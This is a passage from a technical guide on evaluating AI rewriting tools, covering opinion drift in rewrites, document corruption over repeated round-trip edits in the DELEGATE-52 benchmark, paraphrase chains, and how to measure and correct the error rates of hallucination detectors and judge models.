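The changes were smaller when the model received a full paragraph than when it received only a rating. Across 20 scales, the average effect was 10.5 points with only a rating, 6.0 when the model was told to improve a paragraph, and 4.8 when it was told to rewrite one. These averages include gains that many writers wanted, such as clearer writing, so they overstate the unwanted change.

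The writers' approval was a weak safeguard. They edited only 23% of the AI versions and preferred the AI version to their own paragraph 63% of the time, although most said they did not want AI to make their opinions seem more extreme. In a follow-up study, adding a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance reduced the shift towards extremity from 7.4 points to 6.2, but the reduction was not statistically significant. Generating several versions and choosing the one predicted to change the stance least cut the shift to 3.4 points, but writers then preferred the AI version 49% of the time instead of 59%.

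More extreme opinions seem to contradict the neutral essays about money and happiness, but the tasks differed. Röttger and colleagues always gave the models a statement of the writer's view, while a person who only asks for an essay on an open question may get a balanced one. Self-selection among the heavy users could also explain some of the difference.

### Separating direction from strength

A rewriting tool can push opinions towards one side, make both sides more extreme, or make both more neutral. To tell these apart, a tester needs sources from both sides. Let a be the average change in score for sources in favour, and b the average change for sources against. Then

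direction = (a + b) ÷ 2

strength = (a − b) ÷ 2

Suppose the score for sources in favour rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and the score for sources against falls from 0.20 to 0.16. Then a is 0.10 and b is −0.04, so the direction is 0.03 towards approval and the strength is 0.07, meaning that both sides became more extreme. If every rewrite moved towards 0.5, the strength would be negative. A test with sources from only one side can't separate direction from strength.

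The clinic note can supply such a pair. In one version, the manager thinks the system is probably worth keeping despite the complaints, and in the other, with the same facts and the same degree of doubt, that it probably isn't. The tester sends both through each type of request, has annotators score the opinion in the sources and the outputs, and repeats this with many other pairs. A few people should also polish some of the same texts by hand. If their versions also score higher than the originals, part of the apparent bias comes from the scoring or from polishing in general. Even a small shift in one direction is worth recording, because a text may go through several edits before anyone reads it.

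## Measuring damage that builds up over repeated edits

A report may go through twenty edits in a month, and few people reread the whole text after each one. An error from the third edit can still be there at the twentieth, along with any errors added since. This is hard to test because the text is supposed to change at every step, so checking the twentieth version seems to require someone to write out what it should say.

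In round-trip testing, the tester pairs an edit with its inverse, has the model carry out both, and compares the result with the original. A perfect editor would return the original text, so the tester needs no other reference. The idea comes from machine translation, where researchers have long translated sentences into another language and back.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, used the method to build DELEGATE-52, a set of editing tasks for 52 kinds of document. One document is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. A round trip with it goes like this:

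1. The model receives the ledger and splits it into separate files, one for each category of expense.
2. In a new session, the model receives those files and merges them into one ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the merged ledger with the original and gives a score from 0 to 1.

If s is the original, F the edit, B its inverse and sim the measure of similarity, the score is

sim(s, B(F(s)))

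The tester can then have the model make another pair of edits to the merged ledger, such as converting the amounts to euros and back. After ten pairs, or 20 edits, the program still compares the result with the original ledger.

### Scoring the reconstructed document

The comparison has to detect serious differences without penalizing harmless ones. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate program for each kind of document. The recipe program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing "200 g" of butter to "0.2 kg" has no effect, but changing it to "800 g" lowers the score. The researchers also deleted parts of documents to check that the scores fell far enough. With three of ten parts missing, a document could score at most 0.7.

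They then tested whether a general-purpose method could replace these programs. They scored 9,851 reconstructed documents with word-overlap measures, embeddings and judge models, and compared the results with the programs' scores. Scores from GPT 5.4, the best judge model, had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the programs' scores, where 1 means identical order. A simple word-overlap measure did nearly as well, at 0.62.

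Many of these documents were easy to score because they were far too short or too long. Among the roughly 4,600 whose length was within 20% of the original, the judge's correlation fell to 0.47, which accounts for about 22% of the variation in the programs' ranking. Every other method did worse. The judges and the embeddings tended to score damaged documents too high because the documents still looked like the originals. Word overlap penalised harmless changes of wording.

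This comparison treats the programs' scores as correct, although their weights are partly a matter of choice. A judge that penalized a missing tip less than the recipe program does would count as wrong. The result is still a good reason not to rely on a single similarity score for a long document. Emails and reports have no such program, so the closest substitute is probably the weighted list of claims already used to measure omission.

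### What happened over 20 edits

DELEGATE-52 contains 310 sets of real documents, mostly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, ranging from Python code and crystallography files to recipes and fiction. Laban and colleagues ran 19 models through ten round trips each. The models also received related files they didn't need for the task. The table shows average scores out of 100 for six of the models. The last column shows what each model would have scored if it had kept losing content at the rate of its first round trip.

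| Model | 1 round trip | 5 round trips | 10 round trips | 10 round trips at a constant rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 0 |

Scores fell by about 25% on average for the three best models and by about 50% across all 19. A 25% drop doesn't mean that a quarter of the sentences disappeared, since a ledger can keep every entry and still score badly if many of the amounts are wrong.

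Results varied widely with the kind of document. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models scored at least 98, the score at which Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for unsupervised work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached that score in only 11 of the 52 domains. Models generally did worse on ordinary prose and on niche formats such as textile patterns. Each domain has its own scoring program, which may explain some of the variation.

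Average scores fall smoothly, even though an individual document's score can drop suddenly. Laban and colleagues call a round trip a critical failure if it lowers a document's score by at least 10 points. These failures caused 81% to 97% of the total loss, depending on the model. By the tenth round trip, 55% of GPT 5.4's runs and 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's had included at least one. A user could therefore check the first few versions, find them nearly perfect, and stop checking just before a serious error. A tester should report how many runs include a large failure as well as the average score.

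The researchers also separated deleted content from corrupted content by counting elements such as ledger entries:

- coverage = the number of elements in the output ÷ the number in the original, capped at 1
- deletion = 1 − coverage
- corruption = coverage − score

Suppose a ledger had 100 entries and the final version has 90, with a score of 0.75. Of the 0.25 lost, 0.10 is deletion and 0.15 is corruption. Deletion explained 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT 5 Nano, two of the weakest models, but only 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. Corruption is harder for a user to notice because the document stays about the same length. This method can overstate corruption, though. If a model drops five entries and invents five others, the number of entries doesn't change, so coverage is still 1 and the whole loss counts as corruption.

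Laban and colleagues gave four models basic tools for reading and writing files and running Python code. After ten round trips, all four scored lower with the tools than without them, by about 6 points on average. GPT 5.4 scored 68.3 with tools and 71.5 without. A model that can search and replace text doesn't have to generate the whole document again, but the models often generated the file contents directly. The benchmark also leaves out tasks that a short program could complete, which is where tools would help most.

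Damage built up faster in larger documents. In a test of GPT 5.4 on five kinds of document, versions of about 1,000 tokens scored 97.3 after one round trip and 91.4 after ten, while versions of about 10,000 tokens scored 90.1 and 59.9. Irrelevant files also did more damage as round trips accumulated. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score in the main test by 0.4 points after one round trip and 6.3 points after ten.

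### Predicting a long run from a short one

GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% after one round trip and 71.5% after ten. Losing the same proportion on every trip would have left about 56% (0.943¹⁰) after ten. In a longer run, it still had 58.7% after 50 round trips, compared with the 5% predicted by the same calculation.

One likely reason is that the damage clusters in the harder documents, as errors in single outputs do. If half the documents lost nothing and the other half lost 11.4% per round trip, the average would still be 94.3% after one round trip but 65% after ten. The critical failures fit this explanation. They occurred in 13.9% of GPT 5.4's runs on the first round trip. If every run had faced that same risk on every round trip, 78% would have had a critical failure by the tenth, but only 55% did.

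Documents also degrade more slowly when the same edits are repeated than when the edits vary. Most documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so later round trips reused earlier pairs. In a separate experiment, Laban and colleagues repeated a single pair ten times and compared the result with a mixture of pairs on the same documents. GPT 5.4 scored 87.1 with the repeated pair and 66.9 with the mixture. New kinds of edit seem to cause most of the damage, and the researchers expect that using ten different pairs per document would have produced greater losses than they reported.

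The final loss here was therefore smaller than multiplying up the one-step loss would predict, but much larger than the one-step loss itself. A short test can also fail to show which model is better. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were within half a point of each other after one round trip and almost 16 points apart after ten. It is safer to run the test for as many edits as users are likely to make, with a realistic mix of requests.

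### Limits of round trips

A high score doesn't prove that the model did the first edit well. If it puts a train ticket in the file for food expenses, merging the files by date returns the ticket to its proper place, and the score misses the error. A model that ignored both instructions and returned the ledger unchanged would get a perfect score. Laban and colleagues had a judge model check 12,409 edits for this problem. The models had attempted nearly 94% of them at least in part, but about one in six was only a partial attempt. Partial edits are usually easier to reverse.

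The inverse edit can also add errors, so some of the measured damage comes from a step that users rarely request. If an amount is wrong in the merged ledger, the score doesn't show whether the model changed it while splitting the ledger or while merging it. A tester can save the intermediate files to find out which step caused the error.

DELEGATE-52 requires edits to be reversible, which is its most serious limit for testing a rewriting tool. A summary leaves out details that no later edit can restore, unless the model keeps a separate record of them. A request to improve the style has many good answers, and no single instruction can turn all of them back into the original wording. When a model expands a note only by adding paragraphs, reversing the edit means deleting them, which is too easy to test anything, so DELEGATE-52 excludes edits that only add material. If the model instead blends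 new material into the old sentences, the original wording may be impossible to recover. DELEGATE-52 also can't show whether the additions in an expansion are true.

Microsoft, where Laban and colleagues work, published *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* in response to discussion of their paper. The notes describe the benchmark as a stress test, not a measure of task success or user outcomes, and say that commercial systems can reduce the damage with repeated verification and specialised tools. This is plausible because the study's tools were basic, but the notes give no results for such a system.

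Newer models may also do much better. The tested version of GPT-4o, which scored 14.7, is only 16 months older than GPT 5.4, which dates from March 2026. No DELEGATE-52 scores seem to have been published for later models. The nearest later evidence is *DocOps* (2026), which tests AI agents that edit documents in their original file formats. Performance again fell substantially when a task required the agent to keep track of more steps.

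### Chains of translation and paraphrase

Translating a text into another language and back is also a round trip. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models do this up to 100 times with English texts of 100 to 200 words. One news story was about a lorry driver fined after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrecked a passing £50,000 car. After ten round trips through Thai, the story was about a bus fined $50,000. After 100, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it.

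The models preserved facts much better with French, German and Dutch than with Thai. A low temperature and stricter instructions also reduced the loss. The models had only seven to nine billion parameters, so the speed of the decline is weak evidence of how quickly current systems would lose facts.

A tester can have a model paraphrase its own output repeatedly and check every version against the original text, since each should mean the same as the original. This doesn't require an inverse edit, so it can test requests that a round trip can't cover. When Mohamed and colleagues did this with 30 news articles, the texts kept losing facts over 100 rounds.

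Wording behaves differently. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found that models soon begin to alternate between two similar versions of a text. If T₁ to T_M are successive paraphrases and d is the share of characters that differ between two of them, the researchers measure this tendency as

τ = 1 − (1/(M − 2)) × Σ d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂), for i from 3 to M

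A τ of 1 means that every version is identical to the one two steps earlier. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 on English sentences over 15 rounds, and requests to polish a text produced similar cycles. Switching between models or prompts did not stop the alternation. The same tendency might explain why repeating a single pair of edits did little further damage in DELEGATE-52.

A text can stop changing much under repeated edits even though it has lost some of its original meaning. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), two models repeatedly paraphrased "We begin with a prologue." One alternated between "We start with a prologue" and the original. The other alternated between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue", and never recovered the "we". Comparing each version with the previous one would show hardly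 any change in either chain, so the tester should also compare each version with the original. These short cycles appeared when the models always picked the most probable token. With random sampling, the sentences kept changing for longer.

Lost hedges can build up in the same way. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models paraphrase sentences from radiology reports five times and used a judge model to compare how certain each version sounded. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Assuming a separate 20% risk at each paraphrase, with no hedges restored, would have predicted 67%, again overstating the change. With scientific findings, most of the shift came in the first paraphrase. The percentages are approximate because people agreed poorly about which of two sentences sounded more certain (alpha was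 about 0.25).

Belem and colleagues also found that always picking the most probable token led to more changes in certainty, whereas Mohamed and colleagues found that a very low temperature preserved facts better. Both could be right, since a low temperature can help preserve names and numbers while making the model more likely to drop a word like "perhaps". A tester who lowers the temperature should check hedges separately.

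The apparent damage also depends on what the text is used for. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased clinical notes five times, and the researchers trained other models on each version. Accuracy stayed about the same for predicting whether a patient would return to hospital, but fell steadily for assigning diagnosis codes, which depends on finer details.

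For a rewriting tool, a tester could run the clinic manager's note through a chain of ordinary requests, such as correcting the grammar, making the note more formal, making it friendlier and giving it a final polish. All of these edits should preserve the note's claims, so annotators can check each version against the same list of claims. Some chains should start with an expansion. If the model adds that reminders go out 48 hours before each visit, that detail becomes part of the input to the next request. A checker that sees only the latest input and output will then accept the invented detail as faithful, so it also needs the manager's original note.

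## Testing the detector and correcting its errors

A detector run over thousands of rewrites will raise some false alarms and miss some errors, so the number of flags can't be taken as the number of errors. Published accuracy figures don't show how often this happens, because they come from other kinds of text and often from older models. The tester has to measure the detector's accuracy on outputs from the system under test.

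### Measuring accuracy

1. Draw a random sample of the system's outputs, and keep each one with its source and request.
2. Have people label each output as faulty or sound, following the written guidelines. They should not see the detector's verdict or know which model wrote the text.
3. Run the detector on the same outputs.
4. Split the sample into two halves by source, so that all the rewrites of one note are in the same half.
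5. Choose the detector's threshold using the first half.
6. Keep that threshold and measure accuracy on the second half.

A threshold chosen and tested on the same outputs looks better than it is, because it fits chance features of that sample. For a similar reason, OpenHalDet's scores may overstate how well weak detectors perform.

The second half gives three figures:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of faulty outputs that the detector flags. It is the same as recall.
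- *Specificity* is the share of sound outputs that the detector does not flag.
- *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two. It is 50% for a detector that guesses, or that gives every output the same verdict.

Plain accuracy can mislead when errors are rare. If 3% of outputs are faulty, a program that never flags anything is right 97% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

A stricter threshold flags more outputs, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Some false alarms are tolerable if a person will review every flag, but specificity matters more if the product blocks flagged outputs automatically.

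### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 3% of a system's outputs are faulty, and the detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. For 1,000 outputs, the expected results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Sound | 97 | 873 | 970 |
| Total | 121 | 879 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 12.1% of the outputs, four times the true fault rate, and only 24 of the 121 flags (one in five) are correct. Sound outputs so far outnumber faulty ones that even a 10% false alarm rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

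The tester can correct the total. Flags come from faulty outputs that the detector catches and from sound ones that it flags by mistake, so

flagged = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected rate here is (0.121 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.021 ÷ 0.7, or 3%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula in the same way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. The correction estimates how many outputs are faulty but can't identify which flags are wrong.

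The raw figure can also be too low. If 40% of expansions are faulty, the same detector flags 38% of all expansions, and 84% of those flags are right. With this sensitivity and specificity, the raw rate overstates the true rate when fewer than a third of outputs are faulty and understates it when more are. The raw rate also makes systems look more alike, since a true gap of 37 percentage points between the corrections and the expansions appears as 26.

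The formula can return an impossible rate, such as −2.9% when the detector flags only 8% of outputs. When the result is negative, the tester should report zero and check whether the specificity estimate is too low for this batch.

### How many labels the correction needs

Even with perfect labels, a fault rate estimated from a sample is uncertain. If the true rate is r, the chance of drawing n outputs with no faults is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. If people check 300 outputs and find no faults, the upper limit on the true rate is therefore about 1%, at 95% confidence. If a detector with 80% sensitivity checks them instead and finds none, the limit rises to 1.25%. The detector's measured sensitivity is uncertain for the same reason. A detector that catches all ten known faults in a test could still miss 26% of such faults, at the same confidence level.

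The correction adds uncertainty of its own, because sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that combines all the sources of error. Let p be the share of n outputs that the detector flags and r the corrected fault rate. Suppose people have labelled m₁ faulty outputs, which give the sensitivity Se, and m₀ sound ones, which give the specificity Sp. Then

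variance of r = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

For a 95% confidence interval, the tester takes the square root and multiplies it by 1.96. (Lee and colleagues also include a small adjustment for small samples.)

Suppose the detector has checked 1,000 rewrites, and people have labelled a random 200 of them, finding 6 faulty and 194 sound. With the figures above, the corrected rate is 3%, give or take 6.7 points, so the interval runs from 0 to almost 10%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about specificity. The 200 human labels alone would also have given an estimate of 3%, but with an interval of about 1% to 6%, so adding the detector made the estimate less precise in this example.

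Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge beats human labels alone, given the same number of labels. If sensitivity and specificity both equal q, and the samples are large, the condition is

r(1 − r) ≥ q(1 − q) ÷ (2q − 1)²

A judge that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of output meets this condition only if the fault rate is between 17% and 83%. At a fault rate of 3%, the judge must be right more than 97% of the time. Lee and colleagues tested seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

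Detectors can still save labelling work if they guide which outputs people label. Of the 1,000 rewrites, the tester could have people label 80 of the 121 flagged ones and 120 of the 879 others. If they find 16 faults in the first group and 1 in the second, the estimated rate is

0.121 × 16/80 + 0.879 × 1/120 ≈ 3.2%

The margin of error is roughly 1.7 points, compared with 2.4 for 200 outputs drawn at random.

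This estimate depends on the share of flags that are right, which changes with the fault rate. One in five flags was right for the corrections and 84% were right for the expansions, although the detector was equally accurate on both. The correction formula requires only that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. As Lee and colleagues point out, that makes it more suitable when the fault rate differs between the labelled sample and the outputs under test. A tester could use it to monitor a product monthly, and label a new sample whenever the model, the instructions or the mix of requests changes.

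### Disputed summaries

Detectors do much worse on hard cases than on average ones. Bao and colleagues built FaithBench in 2024 from passages whose summaries five popular detectors had often disagreed about. It contains 660 summaries, ten for each of 66 passages. The best of 12 detectors, GPT-4-Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 57.7%. GPT-4o had 56.3%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had 44.9%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

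FaithBench's selection of summaries partly explains these scores. When two detectors give opposite verdicts on a summary, one must be wrong, so their average accuracy over all such summaries is exactly 50%. FaithBench is therefore good evidence that detectors fail on disputed summaries, but it provides little evidence about how they perform on ordinary ones.

The labeling method also lowered some scores. Bao and colleagues gave each summary the worst label that any annotator had chosen, and counted "questionable" summaries as hallucinated and "benign" ones as consistent. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) used the majority label instead and left out the questionable and benign summaries. With nearly the same prompt, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy rose from 56.3% to 62.5%, while a small MiniCheck model stayed at 55.0%.

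Tamber and colleagues then gave judge models more help. Their method, FaithJudge, shows the judge nine other summaries of the same article, along with the errors that people marked in them. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for its best result without the examples. The table shows how often it flagged each kind of summary:

| Human label | Summaries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
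| Consistent | 203 | 13% |
| Benign (unsupported but acceptable) | 84 | 40% |
| Questionable | 67 | 57% |
| Unwanted | 396 | 81% |

The first and last rows give a specificity of 87% and a sensitivity of 81%. In the rows between them, the judge's verdicts split almost evenly. When Tamber and colleagues added "benign" as a third possible verdict, the judge chose it for only 10 of the 84 benign summaries.

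FaithJudge needs labelled summaries of the same article, so it can't check a user's new text. It would suit someone who runs the same test notes through every new version of a rewriting tool. The first round of human labels could help it check later versions.

### How judge models go wrong

A judge's accuracy depends on its instructions. The table shows balanced accuracy for three judges that Tamber and colleagues tested with two existing prompts. TofuEval contains summaries of meetings.

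| Judge | TofuEval, first prompt | TofuEval, second prompt | FaithBench, first prompt | FaithBench, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 68.8% | 83.4% | 55.2% | 58.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70.1% | 73.6% | 66.6% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 76.3% | 81.6% | 65.9% | 62.5% |

The second prompt was better for all three judges on TofuEval, but worse for two of them on FaithBench. GPT-4o's last score may be unfairly low, because Bao and colleagues used that combination of model and prompt to find disputed summaries. A tester should therefore choose both the prompt and the threshold on the first half of the labelled sample, and measure sensitivity and specificity again if the prompt later changes.

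A judge can also err more on one system's outputs than on another's. Suppose two versions of a rewriting tool both have a fault rate of 3%, but the judge's specificity is 90% on the first version and 87% on the second, perhaps because the second reorders sentences more. The judge flags 15.0% of the second version's outputs. Correcting this figure with the first version's specificity gives 7.2%, which makes the second version look more than twice as bad as the first. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this as a general risk of sharing one labelled set between models. The correction divides the error from mismatched specificity by J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.7 here. With a weaker judge whose J is 0.2, the same mismatch would add almost 15 points to the estimated fault rate.

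This matters most when the judge and the rewriting model are the same or closely related. The judge may favour phrasing like its own, or both models may have learned the same false fact. Suppose 10% of outputs from each of two rewriting models are faulty, and the judge catches 80% of the errors by an unrelated model but only 50% of those by a related one. With 90% specificity for both, it flags 17% of the unrelated model's outputs and 14% of the related model's. Correcting both figures using the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the unrelated model widens the gap, giving estimated error rates of 10% and 5.7%.

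Lee and colleagues found that raw verdicts could rank chatbots in a different order from human votes. A judge with the same sensitivity and specificity for every chatbot would keep the order right, apart from chance, so this is indirect evidence that judges' error rates differ between systems. It doesn't prove that judges favour models related to them. A tester can check for that by labelling a separate sample for each system and comparing the judge's sensitivity and specificity across the samples.

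Using several judges helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. With FaithJudge's examples, Qwen-2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o scored 73.2%, 77.5% and 79.5% individually, and their majority vote scored 80.7%. Independent mistakes would have given the vote about 86%, according to a rough calculation that treats each score as the judge's accuracy on both kinds of summary. The three judges apparently tend to fail on the same summaries, perhaps partly because they saw the same examples.

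A judge model from another company is a sensible precaution when checking claims about the source. It may not be enough for background facts added in an expansion, because different companies' models learn from much the same web pages, so those facts need to be checked against outside evidence.

### Flawed labels and the length of answers

A detector can also score well because the test has bad labels. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines a common shortcut in tests with short factual questions, where researchers label an answer a hallucination if it shares too few words with a reference answer. The usual measure is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, divides its length by the length of each text, and combines the two fractions into an F1 score. An answer that scores below 0.3 counts as a hallucination.

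Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris". The answer contains the reference's only word, but its other five words don't match, so the F1 is 0.29 and the correct answer gets labelled as a hallucination. If the reference is "12 May 1942" and the answer is "12 May 1924", the F1 is 0.67 and the wrong date gets labelled as correct.

The study compared these labels with human ones on 200 answers, many chosen because ROUGE-L and a GPT-4o-mini judge disagreed. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L marked as hallucinations were wrong, compared with 74% for the judge. Each method caught 96% of the wrong answers. These percentages would be different in a random sample, but they suggest that ROUGE-L labels are poor and that the judge's labels, though better, still contain many false alarms.

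Replacing the ROUGE-L labels with the judge's changed the detectors' scores. On one set of questions, perplexity's AUROC for Mistral-7B's answers fell from 0.852 to 0.584. This is a drop of 31%, though the study reports 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score. Semantic entropy was less affected. Averaged over three sets of questions, its AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and rose slightly for Llama-3.1-8B.

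Answer length partly explains the inflated scores. A long answer to a question with a one-word reference almost always fails ROUGE-L, so any detector that responds to length will seem to find hallucinations. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, which added no information, raised the AUROC on one set of questions from 0.852 to 0.964.

Length also predicted errors when the judge supplied the labels, as wrong answers tended to be longer. The average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, while semantic entropy scored 0.773 and 0.732. In a rewriting test, the request largely determines the length, so a detector could look accurate just by separating long expansions from short corrections. The tester should therefore calculate accuracy separately for each type of request and compare the detector with a word count.

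*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found a related problem in a larger comparison of 22 detection methods across 12 models and six collections of text. A simple measure of text similarity, with no access to the models' internal states, had near-perfect scores because of how researchers had built some of the benchmarks. Once Hussain and Kantarcioglu controlled for this, most established detectors were close to chance. The consistent exceptions were SAPLMA and their own method, DRIFT, both probes trained on labelled examples.

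Similarly, if people write all the faulty examples in a rewriting test and a model writes all the sound ones, a detector could succeed by recognising who wrote the text. Examples with planted errors are useful for finding weaknesses, but the sensitivity used in the correction should be measured on errors the system made itself.

### Harmless edits and long sources

A good detector should give the same result when only the wording of a faithful text changes. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested six detectors this way on summaries of science fiction stories, European court judgments and computer science papers. GPT-4o changed each summary in seven ways meant to keep it accurate, such as paraphrasing, simplifying, swapping in synonyms or adding a sentence from the source.

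Each of the six checkers scored some of the changed summaries differently. *Logically equivalent negation*, which expresses the same fact through a negative, caused particular trouble. For example, "the clinics kept the system" becomes "the clinics did not drop the system". MiniCheck's scores were otherwise fairly stable but fell for negated summaries, especially of court judgments. UniEval handled negation badly in all three collections. AlignScore's scores dropped sharply when GPT-4o paraphrased, negated or shortened the legal summaries.

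An automatic entailment check compared the altered summaries with the originals, but such checkers have weaknesses, and nobody checked the summaries by hand. Some of the drops may therefore reflect real errors that GPT-4o introduced.

Long sources are also difficult to check because most of these checkers can't read a whole judgment at once. Mujahid and colleagues retrieved the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence and gave the checker those, with or without their neighbours. For the legal summaries, AlignScore's average was 0.36 with no neighbours and 0.64 with two on each side, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject a summary with the average score in the first case and accept it in the second. The extra context barely changed SummaC's averages. The study had no human labels for the original summaries, so the higher scores aren't necessarily more accurate.

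In the stories and judgments, broad claims were also harder to verify than specific ones. When a sentence condenses a whole chapter, its evidence is scattered across many passages, and none of them fully supports it. In the computer science papers, broad claims were easier to verify, possibly because several papers repeated the same general points.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes software that tests judges in both directions. It reverses the meaning of a response, which should change the verdict, and alters only the layout or wording, which should not. For rewriting, the reversals are probably too easy, and the tester should add smaller changes. Starting from a faithful rewrite of "In our trial of 40 patients, the drug may have reduced pain in some", the tests could be:

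| Change | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Delete "may have" and write "reduced" | New flag |
| Change "some" to "most" | New flag |
| Add "12-week" before "trial" | New flag |
| Change "reduced pain" to "eased pain" | No new flag |
| Put the number of patients in a separate sentence | No new flag |
| Set the text as a bullet point | No new flag |

A detector that fails only the first row is still useful for catching invented details, but the tester will need another method for lost hedges. Small changes are worth including in the test because, in the DELEGATE-52 scoring comparison, judges rated damaged documents too highly when the documents still looked like the originals.

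### Errors that people miss

All of these calculations treat the human labels as correct. Suppose 30 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, but the annotators miss 10 of them. The detector from the earlier example flags 24 of the 30, including 8 of the 10 that the annotators missed. Those 8 correct flags count as false alarms. Measured sensitivity is still 80% (16 of 20), and specificity falls only slightly, to 89.3%. The corrected fault rate is 2%, which covers only the faults the annotators noticed, and nothing in the result shows that they missed another 10.

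Fluent text makes this more likely. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports that Liao and Sundar found people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". The participants were ordinary users, not trained annotators with a source text to compare. But experienced annotators also overlook errors, which Bao and colleagues give as one reason for the poor agreement in their first round of labelling.

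In an experiment with 419 people, *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) found that warning readers about hallucinations made them rate hallucinated text as less accurate but didn't lower their ratings of genuine text. This suggests that telling annotators to expect errors may help without making them suspicious of everything. Software can also help annotators. Bao and colleagues' annotators used a tool that let them select part of a summary and then highlighted the sentences in the passage closest to it in meaning. However, an annotator who reads only the highlighted sentences could miss a contradiction elsewhere in the passage.

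The tester can estimate how many errors annotators miss by planting known errors in some of the outputs, or by comparing the errors that two people found independently. If one person finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same, then the second person found two-thirds of the first person's errors. If that person also found two-thirds of all the errors, there are about 15 in total, one more than the 14 the two found between them. This is probably an underestimate, because if one person misses a subtle error, the other is likely to miss it too.

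### What stronger judges would fix

One reply to these results is that better models will soon be good enough judges. Many of the failures above come from old or small detectors, and newer ones do better. In tests by Si and colleagues, for example, GPT-5.2 averaged ten points higher than GPT-4o. Stronger judges should make fewer mistakes with negation, scattered evidence and pronouns, because careful reading settles those cases. Higher specificity would also solve much of the base-rate problem. With a fault rate of 3% and a sensitivity of 80%, raising specificity from 90% to 99% raises the share of flags that are correct from 20% to 71%.

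The improvement in those tests was uneven. On one collection of news summaries, written by models trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, the score rose from 62.3 for GPT-4o to 87.9 for GPT-5.2. On the XSum collection, where summaries often add details that the article lacks, it fell from 74.9 to 72.7. The score may have fallen because GPT-5.2 and the human annotators applied different standards for which details were acceptable and which were unsupported.

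Using a stronger model doesn't settle where that line belongs. Valjakka and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's verdicts on the same answers depended heavily on the definition of hallucination in its instructions. FaithJudge's near-random verdicts on benign additions may have the same cause, since the annotators often disagreed about which additions were benign. A stronger model will apply a clear rule more consistently, but that doesn't make the rule right for a user who wanted a lost "may" to count as an error. It also can't determine what the clinic manager meant by "found it slow" if the note doesn't make that clear.

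A theoretical result also suggests that human labels will remain important. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether a detector can eventually determine if a model hallucinates, given as many examples as it needs. If all the examples are correct statements, the task is equivalent to identifying an unknown language from sample sentences, which is impossible for many collections of languages. If the examples also include errors labelled as errors, reliable detection becomes possible. The proof concerns learning in the long run, so it doesn't give the number of labels a tester needs. FaithJudge offers some practical support, because labelled errors in other summaries raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy by 15 points.

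## Reading published hallucination rates

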